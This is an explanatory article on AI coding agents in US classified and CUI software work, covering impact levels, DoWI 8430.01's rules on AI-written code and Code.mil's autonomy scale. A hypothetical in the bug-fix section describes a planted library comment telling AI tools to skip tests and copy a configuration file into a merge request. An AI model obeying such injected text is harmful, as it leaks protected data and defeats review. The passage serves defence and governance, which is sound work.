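# AI coding agents in secure and classified software development

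## Classified development and how coding agents work

An AI coding agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop with tools, so that it can read files, edit code, run commands and act on the results. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent may carry out dozens of operations before it stops. Military departments, intelligence agencies and their contractors build a lot of software, often where the code, the test data or the network needs protection. Using an agent there raises questions that a commercial office can mostly ignore: which computer may run the model, which files the model may receive, whose permissions the agent works under, and who is responsible for its code. In the United States, the answers depend on information categories, separate networks and formal approvals, most of which officials designed for human developers and ordinary software.

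### Sensitive, Secret and compartmented information

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is government information that is not classified but still needs protection. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* defines it as information that the government, or someone acting for it, creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to safeguard. In a software project, that might include export-controlled engineering data, personal records in a test database, or a list of unrepaired flaws in a fielded system. People who handle CUI need a lawful government purpose and a computer system that meets the rules for holding it, but they don't need a security clearance.

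The White House's *Executive Order 13526, Classified National Security Information* (2009) sets three classification levels according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The order still governs classification, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026) by ISOO, the National Archives office that oversees classification.

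Unless a statute provides otherwise, US agencies may classify information only as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Compartmented information therefore falls within these levels, with extra limits on access, though people often speak of it as a level above Top Secret. Sensitive compartmented information concerns intelligence sources and methods, while special access programs protect particular weapons, operations or technologies. An official must approve each person's access to a compartment separately, whatever clearance that person already holds.

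A clearance is an official finding, after a background investigation, that someone is eligible to see information up to a given level. Need to know is a narrower judgment that the person requires specific information for an assigned task. Access requires both, along with a signed nondisclosure agreement. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on satellite ground software is not entitled to read a submarine program's source code, even if that code is only Secret.

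These tests fit people but not programs, since an agent has no clearance and signs nothing. Unless someone restricts it further, an agent can reach everything that the account it runs under can reach, so if a repository server gives a developer access to forty projects, the agent has access to all forty. That matters partly because the executive order lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals a further association that meets the standard for classification. An agent that searches many repositories and summarizes how the parts fit together could plausibly produce such a compilation without opening a classified file. A person who extracts or summarizes classified material must also carry its markings over to the new document, and when an agent writes the summary, a person still has to make sure the markings are right.

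### Impact levels, and the IL7 that officials mention

The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War) has an additional scale for data in cloud services. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the military's shared networks, assigns cloud services impact levels (ILs) based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The table is based on DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

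| Level | Data allowed | Connection | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and low-sensitivity unclassified information that is not CUI | The internet | AWS US East and US West regions |
| IL4 | CUI and other unclassified mission data | For most military users, the protected unclassified network (NIPRNet) through an approved boundary; other customers may use private or internet-based links | AWS GovCloud |
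| IL5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | As for IL4 | AWS GovCloud; Appian Government Cloud |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Private connections to the Secret network (SIPRNet) or other approved circuits | AWS Secret Region |

The entries for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, come from its own page, *Department of Defense Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide*. Cyber Exchange's *Current Cloud Service Providers* (2025), a Pentagon list, shows the same authorizations for IL4, IL5 and IL6. In the IL5 row, a national security system is one that serves intelligence, military command, weapons or similar functions. Such a system can need IL5 even if it is unclassified.

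The step from IL5 to IL6 is the largest on the scale because it crosses from unclassified to classified. At IL4 and IL5, a provider may serve several kinds of government customer over connections that eventually reach the internet. At IL6, DISA requires entirely dedicated infrastructure, separate from the rest of the provider's cloud, though it expects the result to closely match the commercial product. A model offered at IL5 is therefore unavailable at IL6 until a second copy is installed and approved.

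Vendors often advertise a different credential, FedRAMP High, which is the strictest baseline in the US government's security program for unclassified cloud services. DISA uses it as the starting point for IL5 and IL6 and adds military requirements. A coding tool with FedRAMP High approval has already met some of the requirements for those levels, but the approval alone does not let it hold IL5 data for the Pentagon.

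In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI in its "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7) network environments", but did not define IL7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) described IL7 as "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". The published guide has no IL7 and stops at Secret. Its companion for government customers, DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), lists only levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. DISA leaves missions above Secret to other policies and notes that the intelligence community has approved its own cloud services for them.

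An earlier edition of the public guide had a section headed "Beyond Level 6", on clouds for information above Secret. DISA removed it to avoid confusion and possible inaccuracy, according to the agency's *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. A newer edition doesn't seem to have filled the gap. Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), a page by a company that sells authorization services, dates the current release to December 2025 and still counts four levels. It is safest to read "IL7" as shorthand for networks above Secret. The public guide has no control list for IL7, so when a vendor claims IL7 approval, the useful question is which authority approved the system, and for what data.

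### Networks, approvals and software factories

NIPRNet is the Pentagon's protected network for unclassified information. It connects to the internet through access points the Pentagon controls, so a developer on NIPRNet may be able to reach an outside AI service unless someone blocks it. SIPRNet is the separate network for Secret information. Top Secret and compartmented traffic runs on a third network, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System.

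An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or to networks of lower classification. An agent there cannot call a model in a commercial data center or download a missing software library, so the model and the libraries must already be on the network. Some vendors build products for these networks. Palmer (2025), an executive at Google's public-sector business, announced IL6 authorization for an air-gapped version of the company's cloud and a matching appliance.

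Data moves between networks of different classification through cross-domain transfers, which are controlled and inspected. Malware is the main worry when code moves up from an unclassified network to a Secret one, while reviewers must establish that anything moving down carries no classified material. Amanda Phelps writes in *The Software Factory Is Dead, Long Live the Software Factory* that these transfers take hours or days, and that developers in air-gapped facilities typically wait days, and sometimes weeks or months, for a properly configured workstation. Her figures are an insider's impressions rather than measurements, and they appeared in a sponsored feature. Phelps works for Coder, which sells software meant to shorten such waits.

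No system may go into use without an authorization to operate (ATO), an official's formal acceptance of its security risk. For commercial clouds, the Pentagon splits this decision into two steps. DISA first assesses the service and grants a provisional authorization at a particular impact level. The authorizing official for a specific mission then weighs the risk to that mission's data and signs the ATO. The provisional authorization covers a specific offering, not the whole company, and a software product that runs on another company's authorized cloud still needs its own. A coding agent may therefore inherit many security controls from the data center that hosts it, but it must still be authorized separately.

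Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, guidance from a Pentagon working group on AI in software development, requires authorization for AI tools. Generated code, the files that steer an agent's behavior and any automated steps must also fit within the system's existing ATO boundary or trigger a formal update. Turning on an agent inside an approved system may therefore change the system that the official approved.

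Most Pentagon teams meet these requirements through a software factory, a military organization with a shared, approved set of tools for building and releasing software. There are nearly 50, according to Code.mil, including the Air Force's Platform One and Kessel Run, the Navy's Black Pearl and the Army Software Factory. The War Department's *DoW Instruction 8430.01, Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) treats their build pipelines as critical infrastructure. Phelps credits the early factories with proving that modern automated development could win approval in sensitive environments, but argues that every program now has to wait for the central teams. Coder sells the alternative, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. An agent used in military development will usually have to work with a factory's toolchain.

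### The loop, step by step

Commercial coding agents differ in detail but share one basic cycle. Each combines a model, which takes in text and produces text, with an ordinary program that carries out the actions specified in the model's output. The program runs in the developer's workspace, the managed computing environment where people or agents write, build and test code.

1. Instruction. The developer types a task. The program combines it with standing instructions from the vendor, any behavior file that the project keeps for agents, and a list of the tools that the model may request. Nothing has left the workspace yet.

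2. Files read. The program opens some files at once, often the behavior file and a directory listing, and opens others later at the model's request. It reads them under the operating-system account that launched it. This is the first use of credentials, and an easy one to overlook, because nobody types a password.

3. Model call. The program sends the instruction and the file contents to the model, usually over a network and with an access key or login token. Here data leaves the workspace, unless the model runs inside it. Encryption does not change this much. DISA requires that mission systems be able to encrypt stored data under keys that the Pentagon alone controls, but the server running the model has to work on readable text.

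4. Tool call. The model returns a structured request, such as "open this file" or "run the tests". The program compares the request with its permission settings, asks the developer if those settings call for it, and then carries it out. Tools can use strong credentials: a repository token, a database password, cloud keys. They can also be a second way out for data, since a command may download a package, query a website or push code to a remote server.

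5. Result. The program adds the tool's output to the running transcript. The output may hold things that nobody chose to share, for instance an error message with internal server names or a few rows from a database.

6. Next step. The program sends the longer transcript to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns an answer with no further tool request, a limit runs out, or the developer stops it. In the usual arrangement each call carries the earlier material again, so a file that the agent read once keeps traveling for the rest of the session.

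A security team has to watch both what an agent sends to the model and whether its tools can reach the open internet, because approving the model or blocking the tools' network access addresses only one of these. For unclassified work, the relevant rule predates coding agents. DISA tells government customers to ensure that cloud developers do not move CUI from Pentagon networks to their corporate networks or to any IL2 environment. On a plain reading, a developer breaks that rule when an agent sends a file containing CUI to an ordinary commercial AI service, even if the developer only asked for help with a failing test.

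On a Secret network, data can leave the workspace without leaving the network, because the model normally runs on a shared server. That server needs authorization for Secret data. If several programs use it, someone must also determine whether its logs let one program's staff read another's code without a need to know.

### One bug, fixed twice

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a maintenance-tracking application on a Secret network shows inspection dates a day early for units in Japan. The cause is a single line of code that converts each timestamp to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and then drops the hour. An inspection at 8 a.m. on March 5 in Japan becomes 11 p.m. on March 4 in UTC, so the screen shows March 4.

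A cleared developer on the program logs in with a smart card, reads the trouble ticket and reproduces the error with a test record. The developer searches for the date function, reads three or four files, changes the line so the code keeps the local date, and adds a test for it. The existing tests pass. The developer opens a merge request, a proposed change that waits for approval before it joins the main codebase. A colleague reads a dozen altered lines, the automated scans run, and the change is merged. This work might take an afternoon, most of it spent finding the line.

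Now the same developer gives the ticket to an agent. The model first requests a search for date conversions, and the program returns eleven matches. The model reads several of the files, writes an edit and a new test, and requests a run of the full test suite. One old test fails because the code for a monthly report already corrected for the wrong dates. The model requests that code and edits it too. The tests then pass, and the agent opens a merge request if its permissions allow. The whole process might take fifteen model calls and a few minutes.

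The agent saves time almost entirely on searching and editing. The colleague's review, the scans and any cross-domain transfer take as long as they did before, so a program held up by approvals will still be held up. The reviewer also has more to read, because the agent's change touches two parts of the application where the ticket mentioned one. The developer, who did not spend the afternoon working through the code, may be less able to explain why.

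Agents can easily produce thirty such changes a day, and that many could be a great burden, though one is not. Code.mil warns that when reviewers cannot keep pace, human review becomes "compliance theater, not assurance", and recommends that teams track how much review they do against how much the AI produces.

A coding agent that runs under a developer's personal login can reach every repository, stored token and database connection that the login can open, even if the task involves only a few files. If the server's records show only the developer's name, an investigator cannot later tell whether the developer or the agent opened a given file. Least privilege is the practice of giving a person or program only the access its task requires. Applied here, it would mean giving the agent a separate identity that can access one repository and propose changes but not merge them.

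The developer, who was cleared, also did all the reasoning in an approved room. An agent's reasoning happens on whatever machine runs the model, and the classification of the work determines which machines are allowed. Public code at IL2 can use a commercial service with the right authorization. CUI requires a service approved for its level, and Code.mil gives Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, on GovCloud as an example for IL4. For this Secret application, the model must run on infrastructure approved for Secret data, so the developer may have to use an older or smaller model than for unclassified work.

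The last difference is in how the developer and the model handle what they read. Suppose one of the eleven search matches is in a third-party library, beside a comment telling AI tools to skip the tests and copy the configuration file into the merge request. The developer would find the comment odd and probably report it. The model receives it in the same stream of text as the developer's instruction, and has no fully reliable way to tell which text it should obey. Hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, to divert it from its user's purpose, is called prompt injection. The isolated network limits where stolen data could go, but the comment can arrive with the library, through an approved transfer, before anyone starts the agent.

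## The Pentagon's 2026 rules for AI-written code

The Pentagon's binding rules for code written with AI fill about two and a half pages of DoW Instruction 8430.01. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, approved the instruction on August 31, 2026, and it took effect on September 8. Most of the instruction concerns software in general, from licensing to testing. In paragraph 3.6, the Department of War endorses AI-assisted development as "a significant force multiplier" and sets conditions on it. The paragraph does not use the word "agent," but it covers coding agents because they are generative AI applications that produce code. Officials will therefore have to apply wording about "AI applications or services" to programs that open files and run commands on their own.

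### Which software the rules cover

The instruction applies to every part of the department, including the military departments, the combatant commands and the defense agencies. It covers all their software, including national security systems under the department's authority, throughout its life and regardless of how much it costs.

The main exemption covers software that a program develops with money from the four earliest budget categories: basic research, applied research, advanced technology development, and advanced component development and prototypes. The exemption ends when the software moves into acquisition or operational use. A laboratory can therefore let an agent write a prototype without recording which model it used, but the program that later inherits the prototype will then lack a record it needs. Separate rules still require the laboratory to protect CUI and classified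 information.

The instruction covers special access programs, which must also follow their own implementation guide. It does not change the authority of the Director of National Intelligence, who sets policy for protecting the intelligence community's information systems. An agency that belongs to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community must therefore satisfy both sets of rules. The under secretary for intelligence and security is responsible for explaining how the instruction applies to defense intelligence, national security systems and special access programs.

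Paragraph 3.6 applies the same clauses to unclassified and classified work. In practice, a CUI repository and a Secret one differ in the systems that officials have authorized for each. A component (the department's word for a service, command or agency) can request an exception through an online portal. The instruction gives no criteria for granting one and does not name the official who decides.

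### Accountability and "unverified input"

Under the instruction, developers and their teams "remain fully accountable for the security, functionality, and integrity" of code they generate or modify with AI. Using AI does not absolve the developer or the government of responsibility for the result. In *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, Harper (2026) took this to mean that personnel "could be on the hook if things go badly". But the instruction sets no penalty and does not define "developer". When an agent works overnight from a trouble ticket, the developer could be the person who wrote the ticket, the one who configured the agent, or the one who approved the merge request.

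The instruction names developers first, but the Department of War's more specific workflow guidance on Code.mil makes the person who reviews and approves AI-generated work accountable for it. On teams that mix government and contractor staff, accountability runs through contracting officers, their representatives, program managers and government technical leads, "not the individual contractor developer". The two documents are hard to reconcile, and only the instruction is binding, so a contractor's programmer would be unwise to rely on the guidance for protection. Programs can reduce the uncertainty by naming an approver for each kind of change in advance, and the guidance recommends deciding which of those approvers must be government employees.

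AI-generated code also counts as "unverified input". Programmers normally treat data from an outside user as untrusted until the program has checked it, and the instruction applies the same practice to AI-generated code. A team cannot argue that a change is safe because it came from an approved model. The phrase probably changes less than it seems to, because paragraph 3.5 requires security evidence for all software, including handwritten code.

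### Where non-public code may go

Paragraph 3.6.b is the strictest of the AI rules. It covers "non-public DoW information", which includes code, configuration scripts, infrastructure definitions, schematics and documentation. Nobody may enter this information into a generative AI service, or let the service process it, unless the service resides on DoW information systems and department personnel are approved to use it. A personal subscription to a commercial coding agent, like the one in the NIPRNet incident described later, would ordinarily meet neither condition.

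For agents, the word "processed" matters more than "entered", because an agent can send files to the model without anyone choosing to share them. A developer could break the rule just by starting an unapproved agent in the wrong folder.

The rule also protects much more than CUI, since even an ordinary build script is non-public until the department releases it. The department treats code with a specific military or space application as controlled technical information, a type of CUI, from the moment someone writes it. The instruction sets IL2 as the minimum for software factories in the cloud, but IL2 cannot hold CUI. A team writing satellite code in the cloud therefore needs at least IL4 for both the repository and the model.

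The meaning of "reside on DoW information systems" is less clear. A model on a department-owned server plainly qualifies, and a commercial cloud service under a mission's own ATO probably does too, but a service on a contractor's corporate network may not. The clause cites an older instruction on protecting unclassified Pentagon information on non-Pentagon systems, which suggests that the drafters had contractors in mind. But contractors need an official answer, because the clause, read literally, would bar them from using a coding agent on their own networks for non-public code, however well they protect those networks.

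### How a tool gets approved

For the department's proprietary software, components may use only AI tools that have formal cybersecurity approval and were "developed with AI cybersecurity requirements" from the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025). That guide describes its content as "tailoring guidance and best practices" and lets organizations choose the measures that are appropriate and feasible for them. The 2026 instruction therefore makes largely optional guidance a binding condition. A company that sells the same agent to every customer probably did not follow a Pentagon guide while building it. The condition is workable if it means that assessors must apply the guide's requirements before they approve the tool.

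The guide divides an AI system into a model and the infrastructure that hosts it. Only the infrastructure needs an authorization to operate (ATO). A cybersecurity team assesses the model and adds the evidence to the infrastructure's authorization package. This evidence includes the model's source, its training background, and the results of scans and security tests. Adding a model to an authorized system usually requires no new authorization, though the authorizing official can decide otherwise. If a scan finds a high or critical flaw that nobody can fix before deployment, the official must either refuse authorization or justify the risk in a tracked remediation plan.

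Most of a coding agent's risk may lie outside the model, in the program that holds credentials and runs commands. The guide requires a security agreement when an AI system interacts with another system beyond its authorization boundary, such as when an agent calls a model that another organization hosts. The guide sets no general standard for how much evidence is enough, so two officials could reasonably reach different decisions about the same agent. The Department of War's newer risk management construct encourages officials to reuse assessments across systems, which could make their decisions more consistent or spread one official's mistake.

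An approved tool's contract must also guarantee that government data and prompts will not be shared with public or "DoW-external" models or used to train them. Designated authorities must be able to audit and monitor the tool's use, but this requirement does not clearly extend to the vendor's servers. In an unclassified commercial cloud, the government may therefore have to rely largely on the vendor's promise not to train on its data or prompts. An air-gapped network gives stronger protection because the vendor has no connection through which to collect prompts.

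The contract clause does not stop the department from training an internal model on its own prompts. On a classified network, such a model might reproduce one program's code for users in another program who have no need to know it.

Paragraph 3.6.e also requires components to define performance benchmarks for each "AI-enabled capability", meet them before deployment and monitor them afterward. Components must also minimize unintended bias. The instruction does not define "AI-enabled capability", and these clauses fit software that contains AI better than tools for writing software. A cautious team could still benchmark its coding agent, for instance by tracking how many of the agent's merge requests reviewers reject.

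Under paragraph 3.6.g, "appropriate members of development teams" must learn about common flaws in AI-generated code, prompts that elicit secure code, and the risk of copying protected or licensed material. The department has not set a minimum number of training hours or required a test. The listed topics leave out prompt injection and the permissions people give agents, although the wording would allow a course to include both.

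### What AI-written code inherits from paragraph 3.5

Paragraph 3.6.c requires AI-generated code to undergo "the same or similar" review and security testing as handwritten code, in accordance with paragraph 3.5, which contains most of the technical requirements. Any software running on department networks needs machine-readable evidence of its components, build integrity and security.

Component evidence is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable inventory of the software's parts and their dependencies. If an agent adds a library to fix a bug, the team must list that library and all its dependencies. It must also consider the library's maintenance, source, security practices and exposure to foreign influence. For any substantial open-source component, the team must examine who controls the project and what the license requires. Assessing a dependency that an agent added with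 one line could easily take longer than the fix.

Build evidence includes provenance (a verifiable history of the software's origin and build process) and a cryptographic chain of custody. A reviewer can use these to confirm that a trusted pipeline built the program from a particular version of the code. They do not necessarily show whether a person or a model wrote that version.

The security evidence must include continuous or periodic adversarial testing, in which testers attack the software as an enemy might. The tests must cover build pipelines, infrastructure scripts, code repositories and running applications. The list does not mention coding agents, though an agent may hold credentials for several of these systems. Components must also arrange periodic tests by independent government teams, because automation provides only part of the evidence.

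The department reviews automated tests the same way as other AI-generated code, so a test that an agent wrote for its own change is unverified until someone reviews it. A passing result is weak evidence that the code is correct until someone has checked that the test would fail when the code is wrong.

### Whether a machine can do the review

Components must require human review and approval "at a minimum" for AI-generated changes to "security- or safety-critical functionality". Paragraph 3.6.c separately requires that all code be "explicitly reviewed" before it is added to a codebase. The review must check for vulnerabilities, safety implications, logical errors, subtle bugs, possible copyright or patent problems and license obligations, and that security controls work properly. The paragraph does not specify who must do the review or whether the reviewer must be a person.

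The wording favors allowing an automated reviewer for noncritical code. The word "human" appears in the rule on critical changes but not in the rule on all code. If a person had to approve every AI-generated change, the special rule for critical changes would add nothing. The instruction also directs components to automate testing and the production of security evidence as far as possible. It covers automation that uses AI, which must comply with paragraph 3.6, so an AI reviewer would need the same approval and data protection as the agent that wrote the code.

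The rule can also be read more strictly. A software factory that requires a colleague's approval for handwritten code must apply the same or a similar process to AI-generated code, and a scan is hard to call "similar" to a colleague's approval. The instruction also lists secure-code reviews separately from automated code analysis, so running a scanner does not obviously count as a review. Some of the required checks, such as those for subtle bugs and safety implications, depend on knowing what the software is for.

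An automated reviewer can probably satisfy the rule for noncritical code if the factory would accept the same reviewer for human-written code and the tool covers everything on the list. A person must still approve critical changes. How much protection the rules give depends on each factory's existing practice and on whether human and automated reviewers catch enough errors, which a later section examines.

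Much depends on who decides which functionality is critical, because the glossary does not define "security- or safety-critical functionality". Another Pentagon instruction governs mission-critical functions and critical components, but those terms need not cover the same code. Under the 2026 instruction, DoD components must create a risk-based review and delegate decisions to the lowest practical level, so the team whose schedule depends on the decision could end up making it.

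Code.mil's guidance helps a little by telling developers to escalate suggested changes that touch authentication, encryption or mission-critical paths. But the file being edited may not show how important a change is. The date function in the earlier maintenance example would become security-critical if another module used it to decide when a login expires. If software sorts changes into critical and noncritical, one wrong label could let a dangerous change skip the only required human review.

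The human-approval rule applies to AI-generated changes, but paragraph 3.6 does not require anyone to label them. The Department of Defense's *Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation*, a draft on Code.mil, recommends comments that identify generated code and automated checks that warn about or block untagged submissions. It would be simpler to require human approval for every change to critical code, whether or not AI wrote it.

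### From an "AI bill of materials" to a model record

Paragraph 3.6.f requires software teams to keep a record of the "models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software". The record belongs in the software's evidence package, and the instruction calls it "analogous to the SBOM". The department's chief information officer is responsible for defining the evidence formats for paragraph 3.5, but the instruction does not explicitly extend that duty to the AI record.

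An earlier draft, numbered 8430.AA and titled "Software Bill of Materials and AI Bill of Materials", used the term "AI bill of materials" (AIBOM). Code.mil describes an AIBOM as a record of the AI models, training data and behavioral definitions used in software development. The final instruction appears to be the draft's successor, but it doesn't use the term. It now explicitly requires versions, and it replaces "training data" with "significant datasets used to generate or test software", which may or may not include the data a vendor used to train its model. It omits behavioral definitions, the standing files and prompts that define how an agent should act.

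This last omission matters most for agents. The same model version can behave very differently depending on whether a project's behavior file contains an instruction to run every test or to skip the slow ones. An investigator who knew only the model's name and version could not tell which instructions it had received. The unfinished outline of the Department of Defense's *AI Development Tool Supply Chain Transparency Guide* would fill much of this gap. It suggests documenting tool configurations, prompt templates, service endpoints and model versions, along with logs of what the tools produced. It also warns that an update can change a tool's behavior without visibly changing its version.

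Practical difficulty may explain the lighter duty. The Army gave up its plan to demand an exhaustive AI bill of materials (AIBOM) from contractors and settled for a "baseball card" of key facts, according to Breaking Defense's *‘AI-BOM’ bombs*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) presents the AIBOM as an extension of the SBOM to AI systems but argues that the idea needs foundational work before wide adoption, as CyberScoop reported. Some companies already sell AIBOM services, but buyers should check what these record, because a product can carry the label without capturing an agent's instructions.

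### An agent changes a login module

Suppose an unclassified logistics application in an IL4 cloud holds CUI. A developer asks an agent to add a feature that locks any account after five failed logins. The agent edits the login module, writes two tests and adds a small open-source library to count the attempts. Login code controls access to the rest of the application, so the team should treat the change as security-critical. The table applies the Department of War's requirements to this case.

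| Evidence | Paragraph | What the team should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Tool approval | 3.6.b, 3.6.d | Authorization for the agent and model to handle this CUI; contract terms on data and training; a means of auditing use |
| Human approval | 3.6.a | Proof that a person reviewed and approved the login change |
| Code review | 3.6.c | Findings on security, safety, logic, bugs, intellectual property, licenses and security controls, covering the tests as well |
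| Security testing | 3.5.d, 3.5.f | Results for authentication, input checks, error handling and known flaws; adversarial test findings and their repair |
| Components | 3.5.b, 3.5.i | An updated SBOM with the new library and its dependencies; a risk assessment of the library |
| Build record | 3.5.c | Provenance and a chain of custody for the release |
| AI record | 3.6.f | The model and version that wrote or tested the code, and any significant datasets |
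| Training | 3.6.g | Evidence that the appropriate team members received the required AI training |

Much of this evidence covers the tool, the team or the release, so the team does not need a new contract, training course or adversarial test for each change. This change mainly requires human approval, code review and an assessment of the new library.

A careful reviewer might find a problem that the agent's tests missed. If the module locks an account after five wrong passwords from anywhere, an attacker who knows a commander's username can keep the commander out of the system. Both tests could still pass because the code does what the ticket specified. The reviewer has to know that availability matters and ask for a different design, such as a growing delay between attempts.

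The team would also benefit from keeping the agent's prompt and behavior file with the change, although paragraph 3.6 does not require either. The Department of Defense's draft guidance recommends recording the prompt, model and output and linking them to the code submission. Under the draft, teams should also generally not use AI to write or modify code in high-risk areas, including authentication. The binding instruction would let the team accept the agent's lockout code after human approval, but a team following the draft would have a person write the code and might use AI only to critique it.

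On a Secret network, the required evidence would be the same, but the SBOM and test findings might be classified if they revealed a weakness in a Secret system. The team would need to bring in the open-source library through a cross-domain transfer, along with its origin and integrity records.

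## Six levels of autonomy in the Pentagon's oversight guidance

DoWI 8430.01 requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to critical code, but it does not specify how far an agent may go before that person sees any of its work. The Pentagon addresses this most fully in the workflow guide on Code.mil, which grades what an agent may do on a task from 0 (give advice) to 5 (release software on its own). The AI4SDLC (AI for the software development life cycle) working group wrote the guide. The Pentagon's chief information officer leads the initiative, with support from MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that works for the government, according to the Department of Defense's *AI4SDLC DoD CIO Guidance* (2025).

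The guide is advisory. The Department of War's instruction, which the same office issued later, mentions neither the working group nor autonomy levels, so a team can ignore the scale if it meets the instruction's requirements. Code.mil's text still cites the instruction as a draft. The working group has marked the scale as "under active review" and is considering a new structure that would suit unattended agents better and align with industry scales, though it calls the current version suitable for adoption. It does not appear to have published a replacement. A program that writes autonomy levels into a contract should therefore include their definitions, because the meaning of "level 3" could change within a year.

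There is also little evidence yet on how well the scale works. An older Department of Defense draft on code generation excluded autonomous agents and judged them not ready for mission-critical use. The Department of War's *Ways to Get Involved in AI4SDLC* invites early adopters to try the guidance on real projects and share before-and-after measurements, which the working group would publish as two-page case studies under the organizations' names. The workflow guide's references include no such case study. Its levels rest on expert judgment and some commercial research, so a team that adopts them is partly testing them.

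### What each level permits

This table condenses the scale on Code.mil. "Present" means that a person is following the work as it happens.

| Level | What the agent may do | What the person does | Is the person present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Suggest | Give advice, with no file edits and no commands | Reads the advice and decides independently | Yes |
| 1: Draft artifacts | Draft text, code snippets, plans and checklists | Reviews the draft and makes the changes by hand | Yes |
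| 2: Propose changes | Produce a complete proposed edit and a test plan | Reviews both, then applies or rejects the edit | Either |
| 3: Bounded execution | Run commands inside a defined, restricted environment | Monitors, reviews the output and can reverse it | Either |
| 4: Create merge request | Open a merge request with supporting evidence, but not merge it | Reviews the request and decides whether to merge | No |
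| 5: Autonomous merge or deployment | Merge and release changes | Monitors and handles exceptions | No |

Each level applies to a task, not a team or product. In one session, a developer might use level 0 for a sensitive piece of restructuring and level 2 for routine tests. By contrast, the *AI-Assisted Development Playbook* from GitLab, which sells a software development platform, defines five levels and assigns them to whole repositories. At GitLab's level 3, an agent carries out a single task from end to end while a person steers it closely. A vendor's claim that its product supports "level 3" is therefore not very informative unless the vendor names the scale.

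Code.mil lists level 1 of the Pentagon's scale as work with a person present, yet recommends levels 1 and 2 for a nightly security scan that runs unattended. A single task can also span two levels. An agent that opens a merge request with test results has normally run the tests, so it needs the restricted environment of level 3 as well as the repository permissions of level 4.

A more serious limitation is that the levels grade what an agent does to the software, not what it reads. An agent at level 0 cannot change anything, but it may still send dozens of files to a model to produce its advice, so level 0 does very little to keep the information in the codebase confidential. The working group addresses confidentiality separately, by telling teams to use only approved AI services and to decide beforehand which categories of data those services may receive.

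### One dependency update at six levels

Suppose a web application uses an open-source logging library, and the library's maintainers release version 3.2.5 to fix a flaw in version 3.2.4. The new version also renames a function that the application calls in two places.

At level 0, the developer asks whether the upgrade is safe. The agent explains the flaw and points out the renamed function, and the developer does everything else. At level 1, the agent drafts the new version line and the two corrected calls, which the developer copies into the files. At level 2, the agent prepares the whole edit with a test plan, and the developer can apply the edit in one step after reading it.

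At Level 3, the agent installs the new version and runs the application's tests. This is a bigger change than it looks because outside code now runs at an agent's request. Code.mil requires the team to define the limits of the environment and the conditions for rolling back before this work starts. For a library update, the team would want to settle whether the environment can reach the internet and whether it holds any real credentials.

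At level 4, an automated job detects the release overnight and starts the agent. The agent makes the change on a separate branch, runs the tests and opens a merge request, which the developer finds in the morning. At level 5, the agent would also merge the change and release the new application. The working group does not recommend level 5 for most environments and would require formal governance and executive authorization for it. It advises level 4 at most for production releases in general, and prefers that people run them.

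A lower level of autonomy does not always mean fewer errors. Sonatype's *When AI Writes Code, Who Governs the Dependencies?* covers 36,780 upgrade suggestions from leading AI coding tools and reports that 27.8% recommended a faulty version, for example one that does not exist. Sonatype sells products for managing dependencies, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. Still, an agent at level 3 discovers that a version doesn't exist when it tries to install it, while an agent at level 0 cannot run the installer and leaves the developer to find out. Running the tests is much less likely to catch a version that works but contains a known vulnerability, so the team needs a scanner with current vulnerability data at every level.

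### Starting at levels 0 and 1 above IL2

Code.mil recommends levels 1 and 2 for broad adoption, with a person reviewing every change before it takes effect. It advises teams working above IL2 to stay at levels 0 and 1 until they have established their governance and tested it against their own categories of data. Until then, AI-generated output should not interact with CUI or classified data.

This covers every cloud system that holds CUI, so it applies equally to a logistics application with personnel records and a Secret planning tool. The guide sets no separate default for classified work, although it says level 3 at IL2 is materially different from level 3 at IL5 or IL6. Software that a team builds at IL2 for use at IL5 must still meet the IL5 constraints on data handling and provenance.

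Read literally, one of the guide's principles bars teams from exposing any classified information or CUI to AI systems. But the guide also gives an example of an AI service for IL4, a level that exists largely to hold CUI. The sensible reading is that nobody should give an AI system a type of data that officials have not approved it to receive. This reading also fits the binding instruction, which allows non-public information in approved services on department systems.

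The low starting point seems to clash with Code.mil's recommendation of level 4 for routine dependency updates, which makes no exception for teams above IL2. A team at IL5 could therefore find advice on one page to keep agents from editing files, and on another to let them open merge requests overnight.

The two recommendations are consistent if a team starts at levels 0 and 1 and can later move this particular task to level 4. Because levels apply to individual tasks, the team can raise routine dependency updates to level 4 and leave everything else at level 1. These updates are a good candidate because the job is well defined, the tests give a visible result, and a person still decides whether to merge. The working group wants a person to look more closely when an update touches a security library or creates a license conflict, so an update to an encryption library would not count as routine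 just because the version number changed by one digit.

The Department of War's companion guidance, *Navigating the AI Autonomy Continuum*, supports this reading. It sorts AI work into four patterns, from assistive tools to systems that improve themselves, and limits work with sensitive data to the first two. In pattern 2, an agent carries out a bounded job, such as updating dependencies. Under least privilege, it can open a merge request but not merge it. A pattern 2 agent also acts only when a person starts it, so a cautious team at IL5 might have a developer launch each update at first and add the overnight job later.

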